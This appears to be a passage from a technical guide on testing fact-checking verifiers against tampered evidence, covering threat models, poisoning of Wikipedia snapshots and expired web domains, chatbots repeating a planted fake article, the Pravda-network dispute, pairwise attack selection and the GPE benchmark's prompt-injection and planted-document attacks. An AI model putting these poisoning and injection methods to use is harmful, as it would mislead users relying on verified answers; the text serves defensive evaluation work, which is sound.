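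Almost anyone has add access to the web, but fewer people have replace access. A Wikipedia editor has it for most articles, and an employee may have it for a publisher's site, but few outsiders could get it for a newspaper archive or a government register. An evaluator who tests only add access leaves out every camouflaging attack that worked in these tests. If the evaluator tests only replace access, the report may show large losses that most attackers could not cause.

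Many real attackers can change one source but not the others. Abdelnabi and Fritz could not test such an attack with FEVER, which has only one source. They note that fact-checkers usually consult many sources, which would reduce the effect of tampering with one of them.

### How much the attacker may change

The attacker's budget needs a unit that fits the attacker's access. For edits to existing text, the natural units are characters or words changed per sentence and sentences changed per claim. For new text, the evaluator can count the documents added per claim or their share of the whole collection. A share is hard to interpret without the size of the collection, because 1% of 5,000 documents is 50, which one person could write in a few days, while 1% of five million is 50,000.

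An attack can succeed with a small budget. By changing characters in up to five sentences per claim, Abdelnabi and Fritz cut the verifier's accuracy on Supported and Refuted claims together from about 80% to 45.0%. Changing only one sentence cut it to 53.7%, about three-quarters of the full drop. When they planted evidence instead, one added sentence cut accuracy on Refuted claims to 44%, and their strongest rewriting attack cut it to 38.4% with two. They point out that many FEVER claims have little relevant evidence. One edit would probably change the verdict less often for a claim with six independent sources.

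Unequal budgets can make one method look better than another. An earlier method by Du and colleagues, which generates whole articles, cut accuracy on claims labelled Not Enough Information to 15.5%. Abdelnabi and Fritz cut it to 32.2% at best, but they added only two sentences per claim, while the earlier method added ten paragraphs. With one paragraph, Du and colleagues' method still cut accuracy to 19.5%, so the larger budget explains only a small part of the gap.

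The evaluator can also choose whether to limit the number of hostile documents that the attacker publishes or the number that the verifier reads. The GPE benchmark fixes the number that the verifier reads, which allows a clean comparison between verifiers. But an attacker controls only how many documents to publish, and the retriever determines how many of them the verifier reads. A limit on published documents is therefore closer to the attacker's real limit, and the evaluator can report separately how many reached the top 10.

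A small budget matches the many attackers who have little time or money, and testing with one shows how easily the verifier fails. Some attackers have plenty of both, which is a reason to set a large budget. Since the right limit is usually uncertain, the operator learns more from testing two or three budgets than from testing one.

### What the attacker knows

Some attackers have a full copy of the verifier, others can submit claims and read the verdicts, and many have only the claim and the public documents. Assuming full knowledge is cautious, because code can leak and some verifiers are already public. Abdelnabi and Fritz chose KGAT partly because its code was public and easy to use. Assuming no knowledge is more realistic for a commercial service, but it leaves out insiders and anyone who learns from the system's answers, as He and colleagues did from its justifications.

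Abdelnabi and Fritz tested three levels of attacker knowledge about the verifier's retriever. To find sentences worth changing, the attackers used either the verifier's own retriever, a separately trained one of the same design, or ESIM, an older and weaker design. The table gives the verifier's accuracy after two of the attacks.

| Attacker's retriever | Character changes, Supported | Character changes, Refuted | Substituted words, Supported | Substituted words, Refuted |
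|---|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier's own | 39.6% | 50.3% | 50.7% | 60.1% |
| Same design, trained separately | 40.6% | 49.9% | 50.8% | 59.8% |
| ESIM | 43.1% | 50.9% | 53.1% | 60.9% |

Keeping the retriever secret saved at most 3.5 percentage points, probably because FEVER claims share so many words with their evidence that almost any retriever finds the same sentences. Secrecy might help more where the evidence is harder to find. None of these attackers had a copy of the network that gives the verdict, so the tests don't show what full knowledge would add.

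Attackers may not know how the checker will word the claim. Abdelnabi and Fritz tested this by paraphrasing the claims while keeping the attack texts unchanged. This weakened two attacks, raising accuracy on Supported claims from 41.1% to 44.8% for the character changes and from 54.9% to 61.6% for the paraphrases that omit key details. Planted rewrites worked slightly better, with accuracy on Refuted claims falling from 40.5% to 39.1%. An attacker who knows roughly what the claim says is therefore nearly as dangerous as one who knows its exact words.

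### Which models and data the attacker has

Many automated attacks need a stand-in for the verifier to check which changes work. At a limit of five character changes, an attack guided by a stand-in verifier cut accuracy on Supported claims to 39.6%, while a version guided only by a retriever cut it to 62.3%. Abdelnabi and Fritz report that raising the limit made the retriever-only version far more damaging, which means that allowing more changes can make up for the lack of a stand-in verifier. An evaluator who sets the limits on character changes and model access separately may overlook this.

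They also reduced the attacker's training data to a random 10% of FEVER's. For most attacks, this changed the results by at most about 3.5 percentage points. One attack, which used the early language model GPT-2 to write new evidence supporting a claim, improved. When trained on all the data, GPT-2 wrote varied sentences in the style of Wikipedia. With a tenth of the data, it wrote simpler sentences that supported the claim more directly, and these fooled the verifier more often.

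Gilmer and colleagues call this pattern hardness inversion, meaning that a stronger attacker appears to do less damage than a weaker one. It shows that the test is incomplete, because the stronger attacker could copy the weaker one. Here, an attacker with all the data could ignore 90% of it. The result for the full dataset therefore understates what a well-equipped attacker can do.

Limiting the attacker to models that the evaluator can run with little compute makes a test easier to repeat, but the limit soon becomes unrealistic. GPT-2 was already old when Abdelnabi and Fritz used it, and anyone can now download a model that writes much better. The threat model should specify the attacker's models so that later readers can judge how outdated the results are.

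### Where the texts enter the system

A manipulated text can reach the verifier through its training data, the stored collection that the retriever searches, or the live web. Attacks on training data can affect verdicts on many claims and last until someone retrains the verifier. But testing them requires training a new verifier for each attack, which takes a lot of compute. Attacks on the stored collection or the live web usually affect only claims on the same subject, and an evaluator can test thousands of them with a single trained verifier.

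The best figures on cost come from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). Many large image collections are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. When the owner of an address lets it lapse, someone else can buy it and put a different image there. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two such collections. In a simulated attack on an image-recognition model, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, changed how the model classified a chosen image in 60% of attempts.

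These experiments used images, so they don't measure the cost of changing a verdict about a text. Buying lapsed web addresses is still relevant to verifiers, because it lets a stranger replace the contents of a page that other sites may continue to cite.

Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its articles at regular intervals. Volunteers usually remove malicious edits quickly, but an edit that is live when the copy is made stays in that copy. The researchers estimated that an attacker with good timing could have altered 6.5% of the English articles in one copy. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They consider attacks on this scale unlikely in practice, because Wikipedia blocks accounts and limits the rate of editing. To avoid harming the volunteers, they made no edits and based their estimates on records of past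 edits.

They were concerned about training data, but the same problem affects any verifier that searches a stored copy of Wikipedia, as FEVER systems do. An edit that lasted an hour on the live site could mislead such a verifier until the operator loads a newer copy.

A cheap attack may never have been used. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had bought lapsed addresses to poison two of the collections. They found one suspicious buyer, who turned out to be a domain trader showing advertisements.

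A single false page on the live web has been enough to make chatbots repeat its claim. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) describes an experiment by Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, who spent 20 minutes writing a false article on his own site about his success in an invented eating contest. Within a day, ChatGPT and two Google systems repeated the claim, but Claude did not. The short delay suggests that the systems found the article through live search, since companies do not retrain their models overnight. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), the chatbot Grok was describing the article as a deliberate fake by 25 February. Once other people had written about the stunt, the false article was no longer the only page about the contest.

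### The dispute over content networks

Germain's page had no rivals because nobody had written about his contest before. People dispute whether organised groups can do the same with political claims, and whether they try to. Most of the dispute concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites carry no original writing, only material collected from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, named the suspected tactic "LLM grooming". Its article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, refers only to a "potential intent" to influence chatbots.

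In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Moscow network's false claims 33% of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions, chose obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and did not separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

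In their own test, Alyukov and colleagues collected 416 answers to 13 questions from four chatbots. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim, and 8% cited the Pravda network. Of the 34 answers that cited it, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's questions and 20 to questions about very specific stories on the Pravda sites. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited these sites because of data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little, and that there is little evidence of successful manipulation.

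An attacker can still exploit a data void. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes how a false story can spread through fringe outlets until AI systems pick it up. The Global Disinformation Index's brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) used questions about such stories. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. Many of these answers included a warning or named the source. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

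The largest measurement, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), complicates both accounts. It examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about the 2026 Latvian election. Of the Russian-language answers, 34.6% cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 4.0% of the Latvian ones. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations. Most went to Russian state media and institutions under their own names. The citations were most common on well-documented topics, so a lack of reliable coverage cannot explain them. The rate did not rise before the election, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute it mainly to how the assistants choose sources.

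Other tests gave results in between. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) covers a study in which the think tank Demos asked five models about 50 stories from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. According to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, a Latvian report on the study, 16.6% of answers used the material in a way that could spread it, while 52% rejected or rebutted the claims. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German broadcaster NDR found the Pravda network cited in answers to only two of 30 queries.

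The rates range from 5% to 71% largely because the questions differ. They also measure different things, from any mention of a claim to an endorsement of it. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda* estimates at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers a month in the EU. That figure is a rough guess because it comes from multiplying survey results by search statistics and several other assumptions.

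An evaluator doesn't need to determine what the network's owners intend, because a false page can mislead a verifier either way. The studies support including an attacker who can add pages and is most likely to succeed on subjects with little genuine coverage. They give much less reason to expect a covert network to displace good evidence on a familiar subject. All the studies tested chatbots that answer questions, and a verifier that compares a claim with several passages might do better or worse.

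### How unnoticeable the change must be

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five levels of restriction, which translate easily to text. Under the strictest, a reader comparing the new version with the original must see no difference, as with lookalike characters. A looser rule allows visible changes that keep the content, as in a paraphrase. An even looser rule allows any text that passes for genuine. Some attackers can ignore appearances as long as the text delivers a particular message, and others face no restrictions.

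How subtle an attack must be depends on who might check it. Wikipedia stores every version of an article, so its editors can compare an edit with the earlier text, but a new web page has no earlier version to compare. The required subtlety also depends on how long the edit must last. Carlini and colleagues estimate that Wikipedia's editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. An edit that only has to last until the next snapshot of Wikipedia can therefore be cruder than one that has to mislead readers for a year.

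Abdelnabi and Fritz required their manipulated sentences to make sense and varied how much of the original context each attack kept. They suspect the subtler changes would escape Wikipedia's moderators, but add that this is hard to measure without making real edits.

Strict rules on appearance can exclude attackers who already exist. A test that admits only polished, believable pages would leave out the Pravda sites, which the American Sunlight Project found so awkward for human visitors that it inferred their main audience was automated systems. But when a verifier shows its evidence to a human fact-checker, that person provides some protection against crude texts, and a test with no rules on appearance would ignore that protection. The evaluator should base the rules on whether a person reads the evidence before anyone acts on the verdict.

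### Attackers who have not appeared yet

Limits based on past incidents can miss new attackers. Poisoning a training dataset through expired domains was cheap for years before Carlini and colleagues described it, but a list of known incidents would not have included it. When Abdelnabi and Fritz published their work, people still wrote most disinformation by hand, so a threat model based only on past incidents would have excluded their machine-written evidence. The record of past incidents is also incomplete, since the most successful manipulations may have gone unnoticed.

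It is best to test a second, stronger attacker alongside the realistic one. Gilmer and colleagues accept research on hypothetical threats, although they prefer situations that resemble real ones. The stronger attacker might be able to replace documents where the realistic one can only add them, or might have a copy of the retriever. If the verifier withstands a thorough attempt by the stronger attacker, the operator has less to fear from new attackers with similar powers. If it fails, the operator knows what to protect, such as the secrecy of the retriever or the right to edit documents.

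The two results should stay separate, because an average would describe neither attacker. An operator choosing between verifiers should also give them different weights. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of image classifiers in which one hardened model was worth using only if attackers of the expected kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. Below that rate, its lower accuracy on ordinary images caused more errors than its robustness prevented.

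Adding a second attacker only partly answers the objection. The evaluator can strengthen an attacker only in known ways, such as giving it a larger budget or better knowledge, and a new kind of manipulation may need neither.

### The threat model of the invented evaluation

In the invented evaluation, the verifier's collection contains news and other web pages, along with articles from an encyclopedia that anyone can edit. The operator replaces the whole collection with a new copy once a month. Staff read the verdicts but seldom open the evidence. The evaluator defines two attackers. All the numbers in the table are invented.

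| Decision | Realistic attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong verdict; reversals counted separately | The same |
| Access | Add anywhere; replace only in the encyclopedia | Replace anywhere |
| Budget per claim | 2 new documents, or 1 edited passage | 4 new documents, or 2 edited passages |
| Knowledge | The claim and the public documents | Also has a copy of the retriever and knows the verifier's general design |
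| Models and data | Any language model that is free to download | The same, plus 10,000 labelled claims |
| Point of entry | The next monthly copy of the collection | The same |
| Appearance | Readable text that fits its page or site | The same |

The realistic attacker's limits follow the documented cases. Wikipedia editors have changed single articles, and Germain needed only one page. The evaluator allows two because a second page takes little extra work. Each new document is short enough to form a single passage, so two documents can take at most two of the 10 places in the search results. The stronger attacker can take four, which still leaves genuine documents in the majority. Following Carlini and colleagues, the evaluator makes every change in a private copy of the collection rather than on the live web.

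The threat model also lists the attackers and situations that the evaluation leaves out.

| Left out | Reason |
|---|---|
| Rewording the claim | The operator wants to know about tampered evidence, and a reworded claim may need a new label. |
| Poisoned training data | Every attack would require training a new verifier. |
| Control of the search software | Such an attacker could choose all 10 passages and would almost always win. Ordinary computer security has to prevent this. |
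| A copy of the complete verifier | The operator keeps it private, and the stronger attacker already covers a partial leak. |
| More than four new documents per claim | Hostile passages could then equal or outnumber genuine ones, and few verifiers would survive. |
| Claims that no genuine source covers | Their correct label is Not Enough Information, and the 200 claims include only Supported and Refuted ones. |
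| Instructions to the verifier hidden in a document | The operator tests these separately, because they need different defences. |
| Long campaigns across many linked pages | They exceed the budget, and imitating one convincingly would take months. |

Some of these exclusions are safer than others because the operator can check whether the search software is secure and whether the complete verifier has stayed private. By contrast, the organised rewriting of the Croatian Wikipedia was a long campaign across many pages, and the GDI results come from subjects that reliable sources had barely covered. An operator whose users often ask about obscure events in a war would need to put claims about those events back into the test, with Not Enough Information as the expected verdict.

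## Choosing which attacks to test

A threat model limits what the attacker may do, but the evaluator still has to choose which attacks to run. In the invented evaluation, the threat model allows far more attack combinations than the 20 the evaluator has time for. The evaluator can split the threat model into a few separate choices, list the options for each, and pick combinations that cover the options evenly. Each combination needs actual texts, which can come from published research, real incidents, human attackers or automated search.

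### Listing the combinations

The evaluator splits the threat model into five choices. All the options and numbers in the table are invented.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Goal | Camouflage the relevant evidence; plant false evidence |
| Access | Add new texts; replace existing ones |
| Method | Hand-written; rule-based; model-generated; search-optimised |
| Knowledge | Public (the claim and the public documents); retriever (also a copy of the retriever); design (also the verifier's general design) |
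| Budget | Small (1 new document or 1 edited sentence); medium (2 new documents or 1 edited passage); large (4 new documents or 2 edited passages) |

Both attackers in the threat model want any wrong verdict, which they can get by camouflaging or planting. The medium budget is the realistic attacker's limit, and the large budget is the stronger attacker's. The small budget is for testing how little an attacker needs to cause a wrong verdict.

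These options make 2 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 combinations, or 28,800 manipulated items for 200 claims. Some combinations look odd but are possible. For example, an attacker who knows only the public documents can use automated search by testing each draft on a verifier downloaded from the web.

The evaluator drops camouflaging with add access because this kind of attack barely changed the verifier's accuracy when Abdelnabi and Fritz tried it. This removes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations and leaves 108. But Neutral Noise, an attack in the survey by Liu and colleagues, suggests that this kind of attack can work. It adds web documents that share many words with the claim but neither support nor refute it. According to the survey, it made two types of retriever much worse at finding the relevant documents.

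The danger depends on how many texts the attacker can add. In the invented evaluation, the attacker can add at most four short documents and the verifier reads 10 passages, so the additions can push out only the passages ranked seventh to tenth. The evaluator can use the clean run to count the claims whose key passage doesn't rank in the top six. Even if the key passage stays, four irrelevant passages might make the verifier less likely to use it. The evaluator should therefore record the exclusion as an assumption and say where it came from, so that a reader who doubts it knows which 36 combinations to put back.

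### Covering every pair of choices

Testing all 108 remaining combinations would take 21,600 items. Software testers often have too many combinations to test as well. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a router that fails only when it uses a particular protocol and traffic exceeds a certain rate. Testing the protocol and heavy traffic separately would miss the fault.

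Pairwise testing avoids this by including every pair of options in at least one test. In another of the guide's examples, an application must run on three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases. That makes 72 possible setups, but 10 tests cover every pair.

The number of tests falls because each attack combination covers many pairs at once: it consists of five choices and so contains 10 pairs. The grid has 76 allowed pairs. Covering them takes at least 12 combinations, because there are 12 ways to pair the four methods with the three knowledge levels and each combination contains only one of them. The 12 combinations below cover all 76 pairs.

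| No. | Method | Knowledge | Budget | Goal | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hand-written | Public | Small | Plant | Add |
| 2 | Hand-written | Retriever | Medium | Camouflage | Replace |
| 3 | Hand-written | Design | Large | Plant | Replace |
| 4 | Rule-based | Public | Medium | Plant | Replace |
| 5 | Rule-based | Retriever | Large | Plant | Add |
| 6 | Rule-based | Design | Small | Camouflage | Replace |
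| 7 | Model-generated | Public | Large | Camouflage | Replace |
| 8 | Model-generated | Retriever | Small | Plant | Replace |
| 9 | Model-generated | Design | Medium | Plant | Add |
| 10 | Search-optimised | Public | Medium | Plant | Add |
| 11 | Search-optimised | Retriever | Small | Plant | Replace |
| 12 | Search-optimised | Design | Large | Camouflage | Replace |

The evaluator has to exclude camouflaging with add access before building such a table, because deleting its rows later could remove the only row that contains another pair.

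Pairwise selection gives unlikely attacks as much weight as likely ones. Only three of these 12 combinations (1, 4 and 10) are within the realistic attacker's limits, so the evaluator adds eight more, all using only public knowledge. Six use the medium budget, with hand-written or model-generated text for each allowed pairing of goal and access. The other two use the small budget to plant model-generated text, one by adding and one by replacing.

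Of the final 20 combinations, 11 are for the realistic attacker and nine are for the stronger one. Fourteen plant evidence and six camouflage it. Since the realistic attacker can replace texts only in the encyclopedia, the evaluator chose 200 claims that all have relevant evidence there.

The same 4,000 items could instead cover all 108 allowed combinations, with about 37 claims for each, but the result for each combination would be very rough. An attack success rate of 25% would have a sampling error of about 14 percentage points either way, compared with about six for 200 claims. Each claim would also face a different mix of attacks, making it hard to tell which claims are easiest to attack. Spreading the items is still reasonable if the evaluator mainly wants to know the average effect of each method or budget.

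### What pairwise selection can miss

Pairwise testing relies on the observation that most software faults take only a few conditions to trigger. In a NASA database system that Kuhn and colleagues describe, 67% of failures needed only one condition, 93% needed at most two, and 98% needed at most three. Across all the software they studied, no failure needed more than six. They still warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of faults, or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering combinations of four to six conditions for strong assurance, but adds that even this does not guarantee finding every defect.

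None of these studies covers verifiers, and there is reason to doubt that the pattern applies to them. Ordinary software often fails where its code checks for specific conditions, such as pressure below 10 and volume above 300. A neural network has no such explicit checks, and its verdict can depend on many words at once. Even so, testers have recently begun to use combinatorial methods on language models, according to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026). *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods as assuming that a few factors cause most failures.

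The plan may miss a failure that occurs only when three specific options are used together. For example, none of the 20 combinations uses model-generated text with both a copy of the retriever and the large budget, although each pair of those options appears in at least one combination. Covering every triple of method, knowledge and budget would take at least 36 combinations, and the 20 in the plan cover only 15 of those triples.

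Each combination also covers many possible texts. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) argue that if no fault needs more than a certain number of conditions to appear, testing all combinations of that many conditions is effectively exhaustive. They limit this argument to variables with a small set of discrete values. The grid treats "model-generated" as one value, but a language model can write countless different texts for the same claim. The invented evaluation tries only one of them, and if that text fails to change the verdict, another might succeed.

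In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how much pairwise selection misses in models that answer questions about pictures. They applied 400 combinations of image damage and typing errors to each question, so they could check any smaller selection against the full results. They looked at questions that a model answered correctly when only the picture or only the wording changed, but got wrong under at least one combination. The table gives the share of these questions that 25 tests found, as a range across four models.

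| How the 25 tests were chosen | Affected questions found |
|---|---|
| At random | 40% to 46% |
| Pairwise, averaged over 64 selections | 51% to 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 61% to 68% |
| Combinations that most often caused errors in other models | 66% to 80% |

The figures may be different for verifiers, because blurred pictures and typing errors are not deliberate attacks. But the results suggest that an evaluator with test records from earlier verifiers should use them to choose some of the combinations. Testing only the strongest changes would also be a mistake, because the two best models still failed under other combinations on 11% to 14% of the questions they had answered correctly under all 25 combinations of the strongest changes.

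Another option is to predict the results of untested combinations. Arif and colleagues trained a predictor on tests with one or two changes, then used it to estimate a model's accuracy under three or four. The overall error was less than 7% on four image tasks and one language task. A similar predictor might help an evaluator decide which of the remaining 88 combinations to test next. However, it estimates average accuracy, so it may miss the unusual failures an attacker looks for.

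The average result of a pairwise plan is also a poor estimate of how often a system fails in normal use. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) tested an object detector on pairwise and larger combinations, and concluded that such tests will never reproduce the developer's own quality measures. "Never" is too strong a conclusion from one simple experiment, but these tests can include rare combinations as often as common ones, which would explain a mismatch.

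### The GPE benchmark

GPE, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, gives some direct evidence that combinations matter for verifiers. Its 638 claims cover politics, entertainment, science, medicine and health, history, and everyday knowledge, and come from fact-checking sites, news organisations and official bodies such as the World Health Organization. A language-model agent collected evidence for each claim and another model suggested a label, which human annotators confirmed or corrected.

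GPE uses four kinds of manipulated evidence:

- **FakeGPT** generates fluent, persuasive passages that stay on the claim's subject but lead to a wrong conclusion.
- **PoisonedRAG** generates documents that argue for a chosen wrong label, usually the opposite of the correct one.
- **ATA** keeps a genuine document's style and apparent source but changes decisive details.
- **Ignore Injection** adds a passage that poses as an official document and tells the verifier to disregard the other evidence.

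For each claim, every verifier gets the same three documents, with up to all three replaced, so differences between verifiers can't come from retrieval.

They tested four verification methods, each with two language models. The direct method makes a single judgement, while RAFTS first argues both sides. SAFE breaks the claim into individual facts and checks each one, and STEEL assesses the evidence in several stages. The table gives their accuracy with GPT-5.4. In each pair of figures, the first is with one document replaced and the second with all three.

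| Method | Clean | FakeGPT | PoisonedRAG | ATA | Ignore Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 50.2% | 46.2%, 4.2% | 37.9%, 8.9% | 38.7%, 18.2% | 40.9%, 1.9% |
| RAFTS | 51.7% | 27.3%, 15.4% | 14.1%, 13.5% | 9.2%, 9.1% | 22.3%, 14.6% |
| SAFE | 49.2% | 32.9%, 3.8% | 21.2%, 5.8% | 16.8%, 4.4% | 27.1%, 2.8% |
| STEEL | 53.9% | 44.2%, 13.8% | 35.9%, 8.2% | 32.9%, 6.3% | 52.5%, 42.8% |

The most damaging attack depends on the budget, meaning the number of documents replaced. With one document replaced, ATA hurts the direct method more than FakeGPT does. With all three replaced, FakeGPT cuts the direct method's accuracy to 4.2%, while ATA leaves it at 18.2%. An evaluator who tested each attack at only one budget could rank them wrongly, so it is worth testing every pair of attack and budget. GPE varies only these two choices, so it can't show whether combinations of three choices also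 matter.

Averages can also hide serious weaknesses. With all three documents replaced, average accuracy across both language models and all four methods was 9.2% under ATA, 11.6% under FakeGPT, 12.2% under PoisonedRAG and 14.6% under Ignore Injection. Ignore Injection was the most damaging attack for both the direct method and SAFE, and its average is higher only because RAFTS and especially STEEL resisted it better. Under Ignore Injection with two documents replaced, STEEL was still almost as accurate (53.3%) as on clean evidence, but it did badly against false content. This supports testing hidden instructions separately, as the operator in the invented evaluation does.

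Accuracy under attack also depends on the language model. When ATA altered one document, RAFTS was 31.5% accurate with DeepSeek-V4-Flash but 9.2% with GPT-5.4. A result for a verification method may therefore not hold after the operator changes the underlying model.

ATA was consistently damaging across the six subjects, and no method was the most accurate in every subject on clean evidence. With about 106 claims per subject, each accuracy figure has a sampling error of up to 10 percentage points either way, so many of the smaller differences between subjects may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

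GPE leaves out much of the grid. It supplies the evidence directly, so it can't test attacks that hide a document from the retriever or whether a planted document would be retrieved. The experiments replace original documents instead of adding planted ones beside them, and they don't vary how much the attacker knows about the verifier. The published figures give accuracy under attack but not which verdicts changed, so readers can't calculate the attack success rate. When all three documents are adversarial, the verifier has no genuine evidence and can reach the right label only by using what the language model learned in training or by rejecting the documents.

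### Where to find the attacks

Published taxonomies are the easiest source of attacks for the plan. The survey by Liu and colleagues covers 53 attacks, only 13 of which alter the evidence (though its table of evidence attacks lists 14). It organises the attacks by target, either evidence retrieval or verdict prediction, and by the size of the edit, from single characters to whole articles and collections of documents.

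These dimensions help an evaluator notice, for example, that every attack in a draft plan edits single words, but they leave out most of what a threat model specifies. Liu and colleagues considered organising attacks by details such as the attacker's access to the model, but decided that studies report them too inconsistently. Their separate tables of these details show another gap, since none of the evidence attacks assumes full access to the model that gives the verdict.

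The survey also found no common benchmark. Studies use different verifiers, scores and budgets, so an evaluator can't pick the strongest attacks by comparing published figures. Researchers tested 13 of the table's 14 evidence attacks on FEVER, which uses Wikipedia as evidence. An attack that works there may fail on news articles, and vice versa. Existing defences address only two of the evidence attacks. The survey predates GPE, so an evaluator who relies on it also has to search for newer attacks.

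Even a large collection of published attacks can leave combinations of attack properties untested. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) studied benchmarks for prompt injection, which hides instructions to a model inside a text. It described attacks by nine yes-or-no properties, such as whether the instruction takes effect only under some condition, and checked which pairs of properties the benchmarks tested together. Together, the benchmarks covered the individual properties broadly but missed many combinations of the less common ones. An evaluator can check a collection of evidence attacks in the same way.

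Real incidents are the best guide to what attackers do, and several cases from earlier sections fit the grid. Germain's article about an eating contest he invented fits combination 1, because one person wrote the page by hand and added it without special knowledge. The Wikipedia edit that made a controversial medical procedure look well studied is hand-written planting with replace access, and the deletion of political scandals is hand-written camouflaging. Both are among the eight extra combinations. But few incidents are well documented, and reports seldom mention failed attempts.

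Human attackers can invent manipulations that are in neither the literature nor the incident record. The FEVER 2.0 contest used people to attack claims, and Liu and colleagues describe a multiplayer game in which players wrote plausible claims that were hard to check. But according to the survey, attacks on evidence use either rules or language models. An evaluator who wants hand-written evidence attacks therefore has few examples to copy and must recruit people to write the attacks. The results will depend on who those people are, how much time they have and whether they can see the verifier's answers.

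Automated search can try far more versions than a person can. The automated attacks in the survey alter characters or generate supporting texts, then keep the versions that best fool a stand-in verifier. Search is good at finding weaknesses people would overlook, but it may exploit a quirk of the stand-in that the real verifier doesn't share. It can also produce text that no longer means what the evaluator intended. Searching the grid itself is harder, because each combination must be tested on many claims. How to do this on a limited budget is an open question, according to *TESTNAV* (2026), which studies combined changes to a model's inputs.

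No single source can supply every combination in the plan, so in the hypothetical evaluation the evaluator uses all four. Published attacks supply the three rule-based combinations, and a current language model writes the texts for the eight model-generated ones. The three search-optimised combinations use a stand-in verifier. Three of the six hand-written combinations follow the incidents above, and people recruited for the test devise the other three.

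The hand-written combinations take the most work because they need eight new or edited texts per claim, or 1,600 in total. At an invented average of 10 minutes per text, this would take one person about 267 hours. Replacing these texts with model-generated ones would remove the method used in most of the known incidents. The evaluator also fixes the list of 20 before testing any of them on the verifier, because swapping out attacks after seeing the results could make the verifier look stronger or weaker than it is.

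## Checking that each manipulated item is a fair test

The 20 combinations produce 4,000 manipulated items, and the evaluator needs an expected verdict for each one. Editing the evidence can change the correct verdict even though the claim stays the same, because a verifier should judge the claim by the evidence. If an edit removes the only sentence that proves a true claim, the correct verdict becomes Not Enough Information, and an evaluator who still uses the original label will mark that answer as an error.

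### What counts as the right verdict

An evaluator can judge a verdict against the world or against the supplied evidence. The table applies both standards to an invented example, the claim that the Carrow Point lighthouse opened in 1884. The claim is true in the example, so Supported stays right under every attack if the evaluator judges against the world. If the evaluator judges against the evidence, the right verdict is the one a careful reader would reach from the available texts alone.

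| Change to the evidence | Right about the world | Right on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike characters in the only sentence that gives the date | Supported | Supported |
| A new sentence about a different lighthouse, which opened in 1897 | Supported | Supported |
| An anonymous page that gives 1897, beside two established sources that give 1884 | Supported | Supported |
| A page that gives 1897, beside a single page of equal standing that gives 1884 | Supported | Not Enough Information |
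| Removal of the date from the only source | Supported | Not Enough Information |
| Rewriting of every source to give 1897 | Supported | Refuted |

Users want verdicts that are right about the world, but scoring verdicts by that standard can test the model's memory instead of its use of evidence. If every source gives 1897, a verifier can return Supported only by ignoring its evidence, perhaps because its language model learned the correct date in training. Scoring verdicts against the evidence would count a verifier as correct even when an attacker has completely rewritten its sources and its users get a false answer.

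The evidence standard is better for deciding whether an attack is valid, because it counts only errors that the verifier could have avoided. The evaluator can report the remaining errors separately to measure the harm that tampered sources cause.

"The evidence" should mean everything relevant in the altered collection, not just the 10 passages the verifier reads. Suppose planted documents push the only passage with the date out of the top 10. Not Enough Information is then a reasonable verdict on those 10 passages, but the passage with the date is still in the collection and the retriever failed to find it. The attack is valid because this is an error by the system.

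The original label also affects how easily the correct verdict changes. A Supported claim needs evidence for every part, so removing the evidence for one part makes Not Enough Information the correct verdict. One contradiction is enough to refute a claim, so a Refuted label stays correct until the attacker removes every contradiction. Omitting details is therefore more likely to produce invalid items for Supported claims than for Refuted ones.

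### False text beside true text

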